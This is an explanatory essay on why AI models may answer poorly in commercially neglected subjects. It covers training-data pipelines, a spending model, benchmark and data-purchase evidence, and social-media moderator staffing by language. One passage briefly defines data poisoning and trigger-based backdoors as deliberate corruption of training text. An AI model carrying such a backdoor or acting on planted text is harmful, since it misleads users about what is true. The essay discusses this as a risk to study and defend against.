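# Economically neglected domains as weak points in AI model quality and trust

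## What an economically neglected domain is and how a language model learns about one

An economically neglected domain is a subject that people ask AI systems about but that earns the companies behind those systems too little to justify spending on it. A domain can be any body of knowledge, such as contract law, Maltese grammar or the history of one town. The spending would go on tests, protection against tampering and above all curation, which means choosing, filtering, checking and correcting the text that a model learns from or looks up. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plausibly do worse on such subjects. It is harder to show that money is the cause, since a model can be bad at a subject for several other reasons.

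Weldborough, Tasmania, is a former tin-mining village with a cold river and no hot springs. In July 2025, a tour company's website published an AI-written article recommending the "Weldborough Hot Springs". Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, notes that the article listed them beside a real thermal spring elsewhere on the island. The company's owner had hired a contractor to do its marketing. The owner normally read each post before it went up, but he was abroad for this one. Kristy Probert, who owns the village hotel, told Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, that she was soon getting about five phone calls a day and two or three visitors looking for the springs. Both reporters trace the confusion to the article, not to a chatbot. The following text uses Weldborough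 as an example of how such a page ordinarily gets into a model's answers.

### From web page to answer

Developers begin with a crawl, a mass download of web pages by an automatic program. Many rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes its downloads. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered site names, all collected within two weeks. Nobody reads the pages at this stage. The site's owner or Probert could have stopped the Weldborough error with almost no effort, but the owner was away and Probert has no way to contact anyone who trains a model.

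Developers then filter out most of the raw crawl. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held, a contributor to Meta's Llama models, describes most of a raw crawl as "garbage (or worse)". *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, reports a reduction from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or about one in 26.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection sorts its pages. Programs divide them into mathematics, code, science and engineering, all other English, and all other languages. An article about Tasmanian bathing falls into "all other English", which filtering cut from 100.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6.7 trillion. Reflection first removed near-duplicates, then pages that broke simple rules on things like length, then pages that scored badly with a classifier, a small program that imitates a larger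 model's ratings of sample pages. Reflection found that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical text it wanted to keep, so it wrote separate rules for the technical subjects but left history, cookery and village geography together in the general pool.

These filters mostly score properties other than truth, so they might not have caught the false spring. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models that tag documents on 18 properties, including writing quality, information density, educational value and commercial bias, but not truth. The tour article might score worse for being commercial, but not for inventing a spring. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, does count misinformation among the marks of a harmful page, but the score that ranks Poolside's web pages is based on propella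 tags. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores factual accuracy explicitly; of the four earlier pipelines it compares, two captured accuracy in part and two left it out. Even an accuracy score could miss the false spring, because a program that reads one page in isolation can judge whether a claim is plausible, and a hot spring in a forest is plausible. An encyclopaedic style may also help a false page pass, since *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) warns that filters for "educational" text partly reward that style.

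A rough calculation shows why machines do this work. Reflection had 97 billion pages left after removing exact copies. The largest of the propella models takes 10.3 hours on one graphics processor to process a million pages, so a single pass would take about a million processor-hours, or $3 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. If people checked the pages instead, at five minutes each, it would cost about $31 billion, and most of them would never have heard of Weldborough. That figure assumes a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which Kandpal and Raffel (2025) use to price the writing of training text in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. Running every page through the best available models would also be prohibitively expensive at the scale of trillions of tokens, according to Gan and colleagues.

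Poolside says the web covers topics that would be "infeasible to curate or enumerate manually", so it deliberately keeps a good deal of middling text to preserve rare material. That seems sensible. A stricter filter might have dropped the tour article, but it might also have dropped a hotel's plain home page that mentions only a freezing river.

The developer then decides how much of each kind of text to use. Poolside trained about 60 small trial models on different mixtures, tested them, and fitted a formula to the results. If x is the mixture and f(x) the predicted score on one group of tests, the company looks for the x that maximises

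w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₅f₅(x),

where the five groups are coding, mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, common sense and general knowledge, and each w is the weight the company gives that group. A domain that appears in none of the tests has no term in the sum. Its share of the text can still rise, but only by accident.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model works through the remaining text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token better, whether or not the text is true. Thousands of pages repeat that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but facts about Weldborough belong to the long tail, the very many facts that each appear only a few times. For these facts, a single article can supply much of the model's evidence. Nobody can usefully check anything at this stage, and nobody will repeat it to correct facts about one village,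 because it takes too much computing. Reflection's run took nearly four weeks on 6,144 processors. Some developers add a middle stage with hand-picked material. Reflection used one to find and fill gaps in thinly covered subtopics, chiefly technical ones.

Post-training uses chosen examples and graded tasks to shape how the model answers. People write and check these one at a time. Barber and Denain, of the research organisation Epoch AI, put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder they interviewed said that developers favour what is valuable and quantifiable. A task about Weldborough would be easy to grade, but it is hard to imagine who would pay for it. Post-training can still help indirectly, by teaching a model to admit that it does not know or to look things up. This is spillover, meaning improvement in one domain that comes from spending on another or on the model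 in general.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, looking up web pages or documents when they answer. A search takes little effort and can correct outdated information from the model's training. For example, the tour company has since deleted its article. But searching mostly means checking pages against other pages, and some topics have few or no reliable pages, a situation known as a data void.

The person who asked is the last one who can check the answer. A call to the hotel would have settled the matter, though it would have taken up the caller's time and Probert's. One group of 24 drivers made a detour instead of calling.

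### Neglect and what it is confused with

Revenue is hard to attribute to a single domain, because subscribers pay one price whether they use the model for tax questions, love letters or questions about Weldborough. A more workable measure is ΔR, the extra revenue a developer could expect from better answers in the domain, including any sales that spillover brings elsewhere. The domain is economically neglected when ΔR is smaller than C, the cost of the necessary data, tests and protection.

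Whether a domain counts as economically neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. Travel planning is a large market, but travel to Weldborough is a negligible part of it. As definitions narrow, more domains count as neglected, until almost all of them do. Any claim about neglected domains therefore has to specify how broadly it defines them.

A domain with low revenue often also has little text written about it, answers that are hard to verify, or outsiders with a motive to corrupt what is written. Any of these three properties could produce bad answers even if revenue were high. The table gives rough judgements for four domains.

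| Domain | Earns developers little directly | Little text exists | Hard to verify | Outsiders gain by corrupting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| An obscure tax rule | No | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Politics in a small language | Yes | Often | Often | Yes |
| Hot springs at Weldborough | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |

The pure mathematics row shows that a domain can earn little directly without being neglected. Few customers pay for theorems, yet mathematics was among the first subjects for which developers bought graded tasks, because a computer can mark the answers. The tax rule, by contrast, is thinly documented but worth money to accountants, so a developer has a reason to find or commission the text that the web lacks. Buying text can be difficult, though, because a buyer cannot judge the data without examining it, and anyone who examines it can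 copy it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls this the verification paradox.

Motive matters because some false text is deliberate. Data poisoning means placing text where developers will use it in training, in order to change what a model says or does. Sometimes the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. The Weldborough article was a mistake by a small firm trying to keep its website fresh, whereas a government that publishes large amounts of invented news in a small language is acting deliberately and would presumably continue after the first correction.

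The right remedy depends on which problem a domain has. If text is scarce, the remedy may be to digitise archives, and a larger checking budget would achieve little. If propagandists are active, more text could make the problem worse.

### The chain of claims

The case against commercial incentives rests on three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that low revenue leads to low spending. The second is that low spending leads to lower accuracy and weaker protection against false text. The third is that these problems lead people to trust the system where they should not, or to stop trusting it where they could.

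Held asks students whether investment in data matches what people want models to be good at, which is close to asking whether spending on a domain follows its expected revenue. That link would gain support if data purchases, tests and specialist staff followed expected revenue even between domains that cost about the same to improve. Heavy spending on unprofitable subjects, whether for prestige, under legal pressure or for spillover, would count against it. Researchers have to measure revenue and spending separately, because calling a domain neglected whenever little is spent on it makes the link true by definition.

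It is harder to show that spending improves accuracy, mainly because a model may fail on village history either because nobody paid to improve its answers or because hardly anyone wrote the history down. A useful test would compare domains with similar amounts of text but different commercial value, such as the tax rule and the village history. If the model does clearly better on the lucrative one, spending is a plausible cause. If the difference disappears once the amount of text is equal, or if general improvements help both domains equally, this part of the argument is doubtful.

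Protection needs to be tested separately from accuracy, because a model can be accurate in a domain today and still be easy to corrupt there. A test could plant the same amount of false text in a neglected domain and a well-funded one, then compare how much damage it does and how long it takes anyone to notice. If the damage and delay were the same in both, that would suggest the weakness belongs to the technology as a whole.

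How uneven accuracy affects trust depends more on people than on models. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right in the domain at hand. Someone who has had good help with spreadsheets may trust the system just as much about Tasmania, and someone who has driven to a spring that does not exist may stop believing its spreadsheet advice. Studies of users could confirm either pattern. They could also show that people adjust their trust sensibly from one subject to another, in which case uneven accuracy would still be a nuisance but would do much less harm to trust.

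The weakness in neglected domains is often called "persistent", meaning that it outlasts new generations of models. It may persist because developers reuse old crawls (*Olmo 3* uses 104, running to the end of 2024) and because a domain that was unprofitable to improve last year may still be unprofitable next year. But it may also fade, since better search and better general reasoning help with every subject at once. Researchers can test this by asking successive models the same questions and counting the wrong answers in both neglected and lucrative domains. If errors fall in both but the gap stays the same, the weakness is still persistent in a sense, but if the neglected domains catch up after a model or two, it is better described as a lag.

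## How developers divide their spending among domains

Suppose a developer could set a separate budget for each domain and knew how much better answers in each one would earn. It would add money to a domain until the last dollar spent brought in one dollar. Under that rule, a domain with half the revenue of another can end up with no budget.

### A simple spending formula

Let r be the revenue that perfect answers in a domain would bring, and let q be the quality of the answers, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Quality rises with spending, s:

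q(s) = 1 − e^(−s/k)

The constant k measures how expensive the domain is to improve. Each k dollars removes about 63% of the remaining shortfall in quality, so the first dollars raise quality the most. The developer chooses the spending s that maximises its profit from the domain, r·q(s) − s.

An extra dollar of spending raises revenue by (r/k)e^(−s/k) dollars. When r is greater than k, profit is highest where this equals 1, which gives spending of s = k·ln(r/k) and quality of 1 − k/r. When r is no larger than k, even the first dollar earns no profit, so the developer does best to spend nothing.

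If k = $1 million, a domain with r = $10 million gets $2.3 million of spending and reaches a quality of 0.9. One with r = $2 million gets about $690,000 and reaches 0.5. One with r = $1 million gets nothing, although perfect answers there would bring in $1 million.

So far the formula assumes that a domain without a budget has a quality of zero, which is wrong for a language model. A general model answers passably on many subjects that nobody paid to improve. If b is the quality that a domain reaches through spillover alone, then

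q(s) = 1 − (1 − b)e^(−s/k).

Now there is less left to fix, so the first dollar earns less. The developer spends on a domain only if r is above k/(1 − b), which is $2.5 million when b = 0.6.

| Revenue from perfect answers | Spending without spillover | Quality | Spending with b = 0.6 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.30 million | 0.9 | $1.39 million | 0.9 |
| $2 million | $0.69 million | 0.5 | nothing | 0.6 |
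| $1 million | nothing | 0 | nothing | 0.6 |

Spillover narrows the quality gaps among the three domains, but it also leads the developer to stop spending on the middle one, the $2 million domain. That domain still performs better than it did when it had its own budget, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the neglect was ending.

But a budget can also pay for a specialist to monitor a domain. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that false text makes a domain's answers worthless for that year. In the $10 million domain, the expected loss is $450,000, which would easily justify a specialist who costs $150,000. In the $2 million domain, at a quality of 0.6, the expected loss is only $60,000, so the developer would not hire one. Spillover can therefore make a domain more accurate even though nobody monitors it. Protection might spill over too, if one defence worked equally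 well on every subject.

All these numbers are invented, and no developer knows r or k for Tasmanian history. The formula is useful mainly for showing whether increasing each quantity raises or lowers the result.

### Whose wishes count as revenue

In the formula, r is the money a developer can collect, which may be much less than good answers are worth to the people who get them. For example, two subscribers might each pay $20 a month. One uses the chatbot all day, would happily pay $60, and would love reliable answers about Tasmanian history. The other cares only about spreadsheets and is about to cancel. The developer would earn nothing extra by improving the history answers, because the first subscriber already pays, but it would keep the second subscription by improving the chatbot's help with spreadsheets.

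Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, analysed this problem for a monopolist that chooses both its price and its quality. Prices cannot reflect how much quality is worth to inframarginal consumers, the people who would buy anyway. If perfect history answers were worth $10 million to all users together but only $2 million of that reached the developer, the developer would choose a quality of 0.5 in the case without spillover, while the users' full benefit would justify 0.9.

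The same logic can lead a developer to provide too much quality. If the subscribers about to cancel were the ones who loved history, the developer would spend more on history than its average customer wanted. Unlike Spence's monopolist, AI companies also have rivals, so a subscriber who cares enough about history can leave. This puts pressure on a developer only if people can tell which rival is better at history.

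Fixed costs also disadvantage small groups. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food. A restaurant has some costs that stay the same however few people eat there, so an Afghan restaurant will open only if enough other people in Fargo want the food too. The options people have therefore depend on how many of their neighbours share their tastes.

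Waldfogel tested this on commercial radio, using 1997 data on nearly 6,000 stations in 246 American markets. A station costs the same to run whether a thousand people listen or a million. Tastes also differed sharply by race, with mostly Black-audience formats attracting 61% of Black listeners and about 3% of white listeners. Across markets, an extra million Black residents was associated with 6.9 more stations aimed at Black listeners, and an extra million white residents with 0.6 fewer. In the markets with separate figures by race, Black residents listened to more radio than white residents did, so lack of interest does not explain the shortage of stations aimed at them.

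Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, later quantified the imbalance. They estimated that a planner would have chosen the radio stations that actually existed only if the planner valued a white listener's satisfaction two to three times as highly as a Black listener's.

The spending formula can include a fixed cost for starting work in a domain, which covers finding experts, drawing up contracts and managing the project. Without spillover, the developer makes a profit of about $307,000 on the $2 million domain before this cost. If the fixed cost is higher than that, the developer will drop the domain and its quality will fall from 0.5 to 0.

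The comparison with radio is limited because a radio signal fades with distance, whereas a chatbot can serve people anywhere who share an interest. Waldfogel expected satellite and internet services to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours'. In Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), the reviewer of his later book found him too pessimistic and would have started with satellite radio, which the book mentions on page 120. Worldwide reach helps a good deal with Afghan cooking, which has admirers around the world, but less with the history of Weldborough, for which worldwide demand is still tiny.

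A language model is also a single product for everyone, which makes it more like a city's newspaper than its range of radio stations. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* describes how extra readers can make an existing newspaper better for people who share their tastes or worse for people who don't. When a developer adds more code to its training mixture to please business customers, people who ask about village history use the model trained on that mixture too. Whether the change helps or harms them depends on how training on code affects the model's answers about history.

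### What developers buy

Developers do not publish budgets by subject, so the evidence on their spending is indirect. Much of the best evidence comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviews cover only spending on graded tasks and on the simulated workplaces, called environments, in which a model attempts them.

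Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, or about 140 for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages if spread evenly.

No interviewee describes developers' spending as close to even across domains. Coding and mathematics came first, and coding remained a major source of demand. One major area of growth was enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer's record or building a pivot table in a copy of Excel. Other tasks cover company growth rates in a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial traders use. One founder said enterprise work suits developers so well because they go by what is valuable and quantifiable.

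In the formula, "valuable" means a high r, and "quantifiable" usually means a low k, because a program can grade the answers cheaply. The interviews also give some idea of how large k might be. Suppose a domain needed 500 tasks at $1,000 each. Barber and Denain cite the start-up Mechanize's estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so the total would be about $1.7 million. Nobody knows how much 500 tasks would improve answers about Tasmanian history, but the cost is in the same range as the $1 million assumed above.

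Interviewees also described fixed costs. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack, the office messaging program. The $300,000 copy would use up nearly all of the $307,000 profit from the $2 million domain. Village history needs no simulated office, but someone would still have to find people who know it and check their work. One founder said finding experts was less of a problem than managing them and controlling quality.

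This is fairly good evidence that one important budget follows expected revenue. But the sample is small, and some of the interviewees sell the products they described. Large developers also make some environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret, so a company could have a team working on a subject that outside suppliers never hear about. Barber and Denain expected the situation to be quite different within a year.

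### What developers measure

Test makers are more open about their choices because they publish their methods. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to compare AI models with professionals on realistic work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it chose the five occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. The finished test covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which OpenAI had calculated wages.

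Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so a small trade is unlikely to qualify even if it pays well. The test also leaves out manual work, work that depends on unwritten know-how, and work that requires talking to people.

Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the test's limitations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews. Experts then compared the AI's work with a human's, which took over an hour each time. The main results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so each AI model tested required about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a year's work for one person. An automatic grader is cheaper, but it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. Given these costs, it was reasonable to start with the largest occupations.

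Cost is a weaker explanation for the choice of domains in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. A program based on GPT-5 writes the questions from published sources and people only review them, so adding a topic is quick (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Even so, the first criterion for choosing the six domains was economic importance, and together they account for 44% of American wages. The other criteria were growing use of AI and a need for factual precision.

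The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including some in the humanities, so the selection is not purely commercial. But all the questions are in English, and Jackson and colleagues wanted to avoid "trivia style" knowledge, which would presumably include a question about bathing in Weldborough. They also drew only on authoritative sources, which makes the questions reliable but excludes any subject that has no such sources.

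A law firm choosing an AI model has use for a test like this, but not for a test of village history. Problems arise when developers use the same tests to decide what to improve. Poolside's formula for mixing training text, for example, gave no weight to subjects outside its five groups of tests. A manager who wanted another $500,000 for Tasmanian history could not show that last year's money had achieved anything. Customers would not see the improvement in any published score either, so few would switch to that developer. The lack of a test therefore lowers r, which in turn makes it less likely that anyone will pay for one.

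Published scores can look excellent even as accuracy in untested domains falls. Suppose nine-tenths of users' questions fall in tested domains, where accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, while accuracy on the remaining tenth drops from 60% to 50%. The published score goes up by ten points. Even a score that covered every question would rise, from 78% to 86%, without showing the decline.

Developers can also learn from their users. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as a company that can turn user data into training tasks. This works best when users notice mistakes quickly. A programmer sees within seconds that a program has crashed, but a tourist looking for a nonexistent hot spring may not discover the mistake until after a long drive, and may then complain to the village hotel rather than to the developer.

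### Proofs and ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, AI was extremely good at pure mathematics and at old ciphers, although the first earned little money directly and the second almost none. The quality of AI in a domain therefore depended on more than the money that domain earned directly.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

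Neither result earns much directly. The Navier–Stokes problem carries a prize of $1 million, while Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 at around $19 billion. Practical uses of the proof may be years away, if they ever arrive, according to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

Historical ciphers are an even smaller market. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026), Church told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers like this one "sit unattended". Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked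 most of the list since mid-September.

The formula could fit these successes in several ways. Answers that are easy to check make a domain cheaper to improve, which lowers k. Prestige can bring in customers, staff and investors, which raises r. Spillover raises b. But a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any result after the fact, so each explanation needs its own evidence.

Mathematical work is easy to check because a computer can mark the answers and developers don't need to simulate a workplace. Schneier (2026) sees the same advantage in codebreaking, and writes in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that AI is good at work involving "lots of searching and testing". A wrong key usually produces gibberish, so a model can discard it and try another.

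Schneier's own example is less certain than it looks. He wrote about a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and the first reader to comment linked to a document presented as a refutation. The cipher is only two lines long and may fit several different messages, so a readable result is weak evidence that the solution is correct. Church asked Tomokiyo to verify the solution to the Napoleonic letter even though that letter had two dozen lines.

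Developers can improve a model more readily in subjects where answers are easy to check, but they still need a reason to try. For famous problems, prestige supplies one. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the work began after the company heard rumours on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Encouraged by this and by the abilities of a new internal model, OpenAI set the model to work on every Millennium Prize problem still open and had a proof after about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states a broader aim of helping scientists do research that benefits humanity. Both motives may be genuine, but the timing suggests that rivalry mattered. The Riemann hypothesis is even better advertising, since it had acquired what Williams calls "totemic significance"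 among people who think about advanced AI.

Prestige explains the choice of problem better than the ability to solve it. It also has little to do with the Napoleonic letter, which sat ignored in an online archive until an outsider tried to solve it.

For the ciphers, spillover is the most convincing explanation. Researchers had already been developing special AI systems for codebreaking, but dozens of solutions followed the public release of general models. GPT-6 Astra transcribed the signs and broke the code from one blurry scan of a page printed in 1969. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that these two skills normally belong to different specialists. Developers had good commercial reasons to make models better at reading poor scans and at patient trial and error, even without considering historical ciphers.

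Spillover also helps explain the early spending on mathematics. Developers hoped that practice on problems with checkable answers would improve reasoning in general, so they expected part of their return to come from sales in other domains. If this explanation is right, they should have lost interest when the benefits elsewhere proved smaller than expected. There are signs of this in Barber and Denain's interviews. One founder said that mathematical tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of demand. The interviews took place before the great proofs of the autumn, which may have changed some minds.

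It is still uncertain how far such abilities generalize. Williams considers the possibility that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could prove great theorems but would struggle to plan a wedding.

Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years, because there is less relevant data to help AI solve them. A model can often work out a proof or a decipherment from the material in front of it and general knowledge, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether there is a hot spring at Weldborough. Spillover is therefore probably high in subjects that depend on skill and much lower in those that depend on isolated facts, so using a single b of 0.6 for every domain is too simple.

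Sometimes people outside the AI companies pay to supply the missing facts. The Straits Times describes a project led from the École Pratique des Hautes Études in Paris that is using AI to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Another project has trained a system to read 14,600 pages of Latin records from Notre-Dame cathedral, and it recognises between 88% and 94% of the characters. Historians would need decades to do the same work by hand. The spending formula leaves such projects out because the people behind them want the history for its own sake.

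Outsiders also do some of the checking. Church could have his solution verified because Tomokiyo runs a website about ciphers and was willing to check the solution. If Tomokiyo lost interest, AI would be just as good at breaking ciphers, but a wrong solution might go unnoticed for longer.

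## What content moderation shows about protection and revenue

Unlike AI developers, large social media companies have to disclose some information about how they divide their spending. European Union law requires them to report how many people moderate posts in each of the EU's official languages. Moderators find posts that break the law or a platform's rules, then remove them or limit their reach. Some languages bring in far more advertising money than others, so outsiders can use these reports to examine whether companies protect lucrative markets more carefully.

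### What a platform gains and loses by removing posts

Moderation is expensive. In 2019, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook would spend 5% of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, on it, which was more than Twitter's annual revenue. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) ask when a company seeking only profit would moderate at all.

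When a platform removes an abusive post, it may lose the author but please the people who would have read it. Liu and colleagues place users on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how extreme their posts are, and the platform removes everything above a cut-off, y. For a user at point x, below the cut-off, the benefit of joining is

U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2.

Here αx is the pleasure of posting, which is greater for more extreme users, and v is the pleasure of reading. The rest is the annoyance at remaining posts that are more extreme than the user's own. People join if the benefit is at least as large as any fee. Users above the cut-off leave.

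Suppose v = 0.32 and α = 0.2. If the platform removes nothing, the mildest 43% of people stay away because the others annoy them too much. If it removes the most extreme fifth of posts, it loses their authors but everyone else joins, so its audience rises from 57% of people to 80%. A platform funded by advertising earns money for each user, so it stops there, because stricter rules would drive out more authors without attracting anyone new.

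A subscription platform also has to make its site pleasant enough for people to pay. With the same numbers, it earns most by removing everything above 0.46. But if people enjoy posting more (α = 0.6), it earns more by removing nothing and charging a high fee to the most extreme third.

| Pleasure of posting | Advertising platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| Low (α = 0.2) | Removes the top 20%, keeps 80% of people | Removes the top 54%, keeps 46% of people |
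| High (α = 0.6) | Removes the top 20%, keeps 80% of people | Removes nothing, keeps 34% of people |

In general, an advertising platform is more likely to moderate content, but a subscription platform that moderates is stricter. Liu and colleagues looked at 103 platforms and found only two that did not moderate, both funded mainly by subscriptions. This fits the theory, but two platforms are not much evidence.

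They also found that an advertising platform may not want better moderation technology, because more accurate removal can shrink its audience. A subscription platform always benefits, since it can charge for the improvement. An advertising company that blames its weak moderation on immature technology may therefore have little reason to improve that technology.

Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, add the advertisers and the cost of moderating. If a advertisers each pay a price p, and moderating with intensity m costs C(m), the platform's profit is

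a·p − C(m).

An advertiser gains r for each of the platform's n users but suffers a loss of reputation, λ, for each unit of unsafe content, θ(m), that remains. Its benefit from advertising is therefore

r·n − λθ(m) − p.

Stricter moderation makes the platform safer for brands, but it can drive away users who enjoy unsafe content, and advertisers pay to reach those users. If users like such content enough and advertisers lose little by appearing beside it, the platform profits most by not moderating. Madio and Quinn also found that stronger competition for users tends to make moderation laxer, and that a tax on advertising revenue reduces moderation because the platform keeps less of the revenue that moderation brings in.

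Neither model includes languages, but each language can be treated as a separate market. Advertising revenue is lower where there are fewer users or where they have less to spend. The risk to reputation may be lower too, since an international brand might never learn that its advertisement appeared beside abuse in Latvian. Both differences would lead a platform to moderate less in small or poor markets. Madio and Quinn assume that the cost of moderation does not depend on the number of posts, which makes small markets look especially unattractive to moderate. In practice, a language with few posts needs few moderators, so it is better to compare languages by moderators per post.

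### Moderators in each language

Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU face the strictest rules under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and have had to publish moderation reports since 2023. In its first report, X, formerly Twitter, listed 2,294 moderators worldwide. DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) notes that all knew English, 81 knew German, 52 French and 41 Portuguese. Zhong's *Twitter only has about a dozen people moderating half of Europe* adds that 20 knew Spanish and two knew Italian. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that X listed moderators for Arabic and Hebrew but none for Greek or Swedish.

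*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compared such moderator counts with the amount of material in each language. It averaged the numbers six companies reported between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and counted an official EU language as having no moderators if a company did not list it. It estimated the amount of material from 375 million tweets from a single day and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. A program identified the languages, and native speakers labelled a sample so that the researchers could correct for the program's mistakes.

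About 16 million people in the EU, or 14% of X's users there, had no moderator for their national language. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives equivalent figures of 8 million for LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million for Snapchat (7%). Many of these people also post in other languages. The languages without X moderators made up an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official. YouTube, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had moderators for nearly all the official languages.

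X had 27 moderators per million daily English posts. The rate for Portuguese was 9% of that, and the rates for Arabic and Spanish were 7%, or about two moderators per million posts. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. Only Bulgarian and German had more moderators per post than English, and Bulgarian had only about 92,000 posts a day.

YouTube's figures fit the commercial explanation less well. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic received 55% of the English rate on average, but most EU languages received a higher rate than English. This could be because YouTube keeps at least a small team for each language, or because the DSA makes gaps in Europe embarrassing. Spanish and Portuguese are EU languages too, but most of their speakers live in Latin America, where the DSA does not apply and advertisements presumably earn less.

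Tonneau and co-authors suggest that advertising revenue encourages companies to moderate in wealthy regions, but they note that higher wages there could discourage it. Neither wealth nor the number of speakers fully explains how many moderators a language gets. TikTok figures compiled by INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate, show 17 moderators for Estonian and 15 for Danish, although Danish has several times as many speakers and Denmark is the richer country.

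Interviews give a better idea of conditions outside Europe. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) is an interview study of automated moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of North Africa) and Quechua (an indigenous language family of the Andes). It concludes that a shortage of training data is only part of the problem. Companies also control the user data that would help outsiders build better tools, and they invest little in moderation for "low-profit Global South markets". As a result, moderation leaves abusive posts up and removes harmless ones.

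The study also gives a reason to doubt that money alone would fix this. Even with more data, tools designed around English would work poorly on languages that build long words from many parts and on sentences that mix two languages. The tools would need to be redesigned, though a company that expected more revenue from Tamil would presumably have done that sooner.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, spent 18 months on the same four languages. Its *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) draws on interviews with social media users and digital rights advocates, among others. For the Tamil part, researchers surveyed 147 frequent users and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and company safety staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*. Participants like these can describe how moderation fails, some from having worked in it, but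 they are less able to say how much of the neglect is due to low profits, because platforms do not publish revenue by language.

### What the counts leave out

A platform can employ many moderators and still leave most abuse online. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022 in eight languages, including English, German, Arabic and Spanish. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets, and the removal rate had no detectable link to language.

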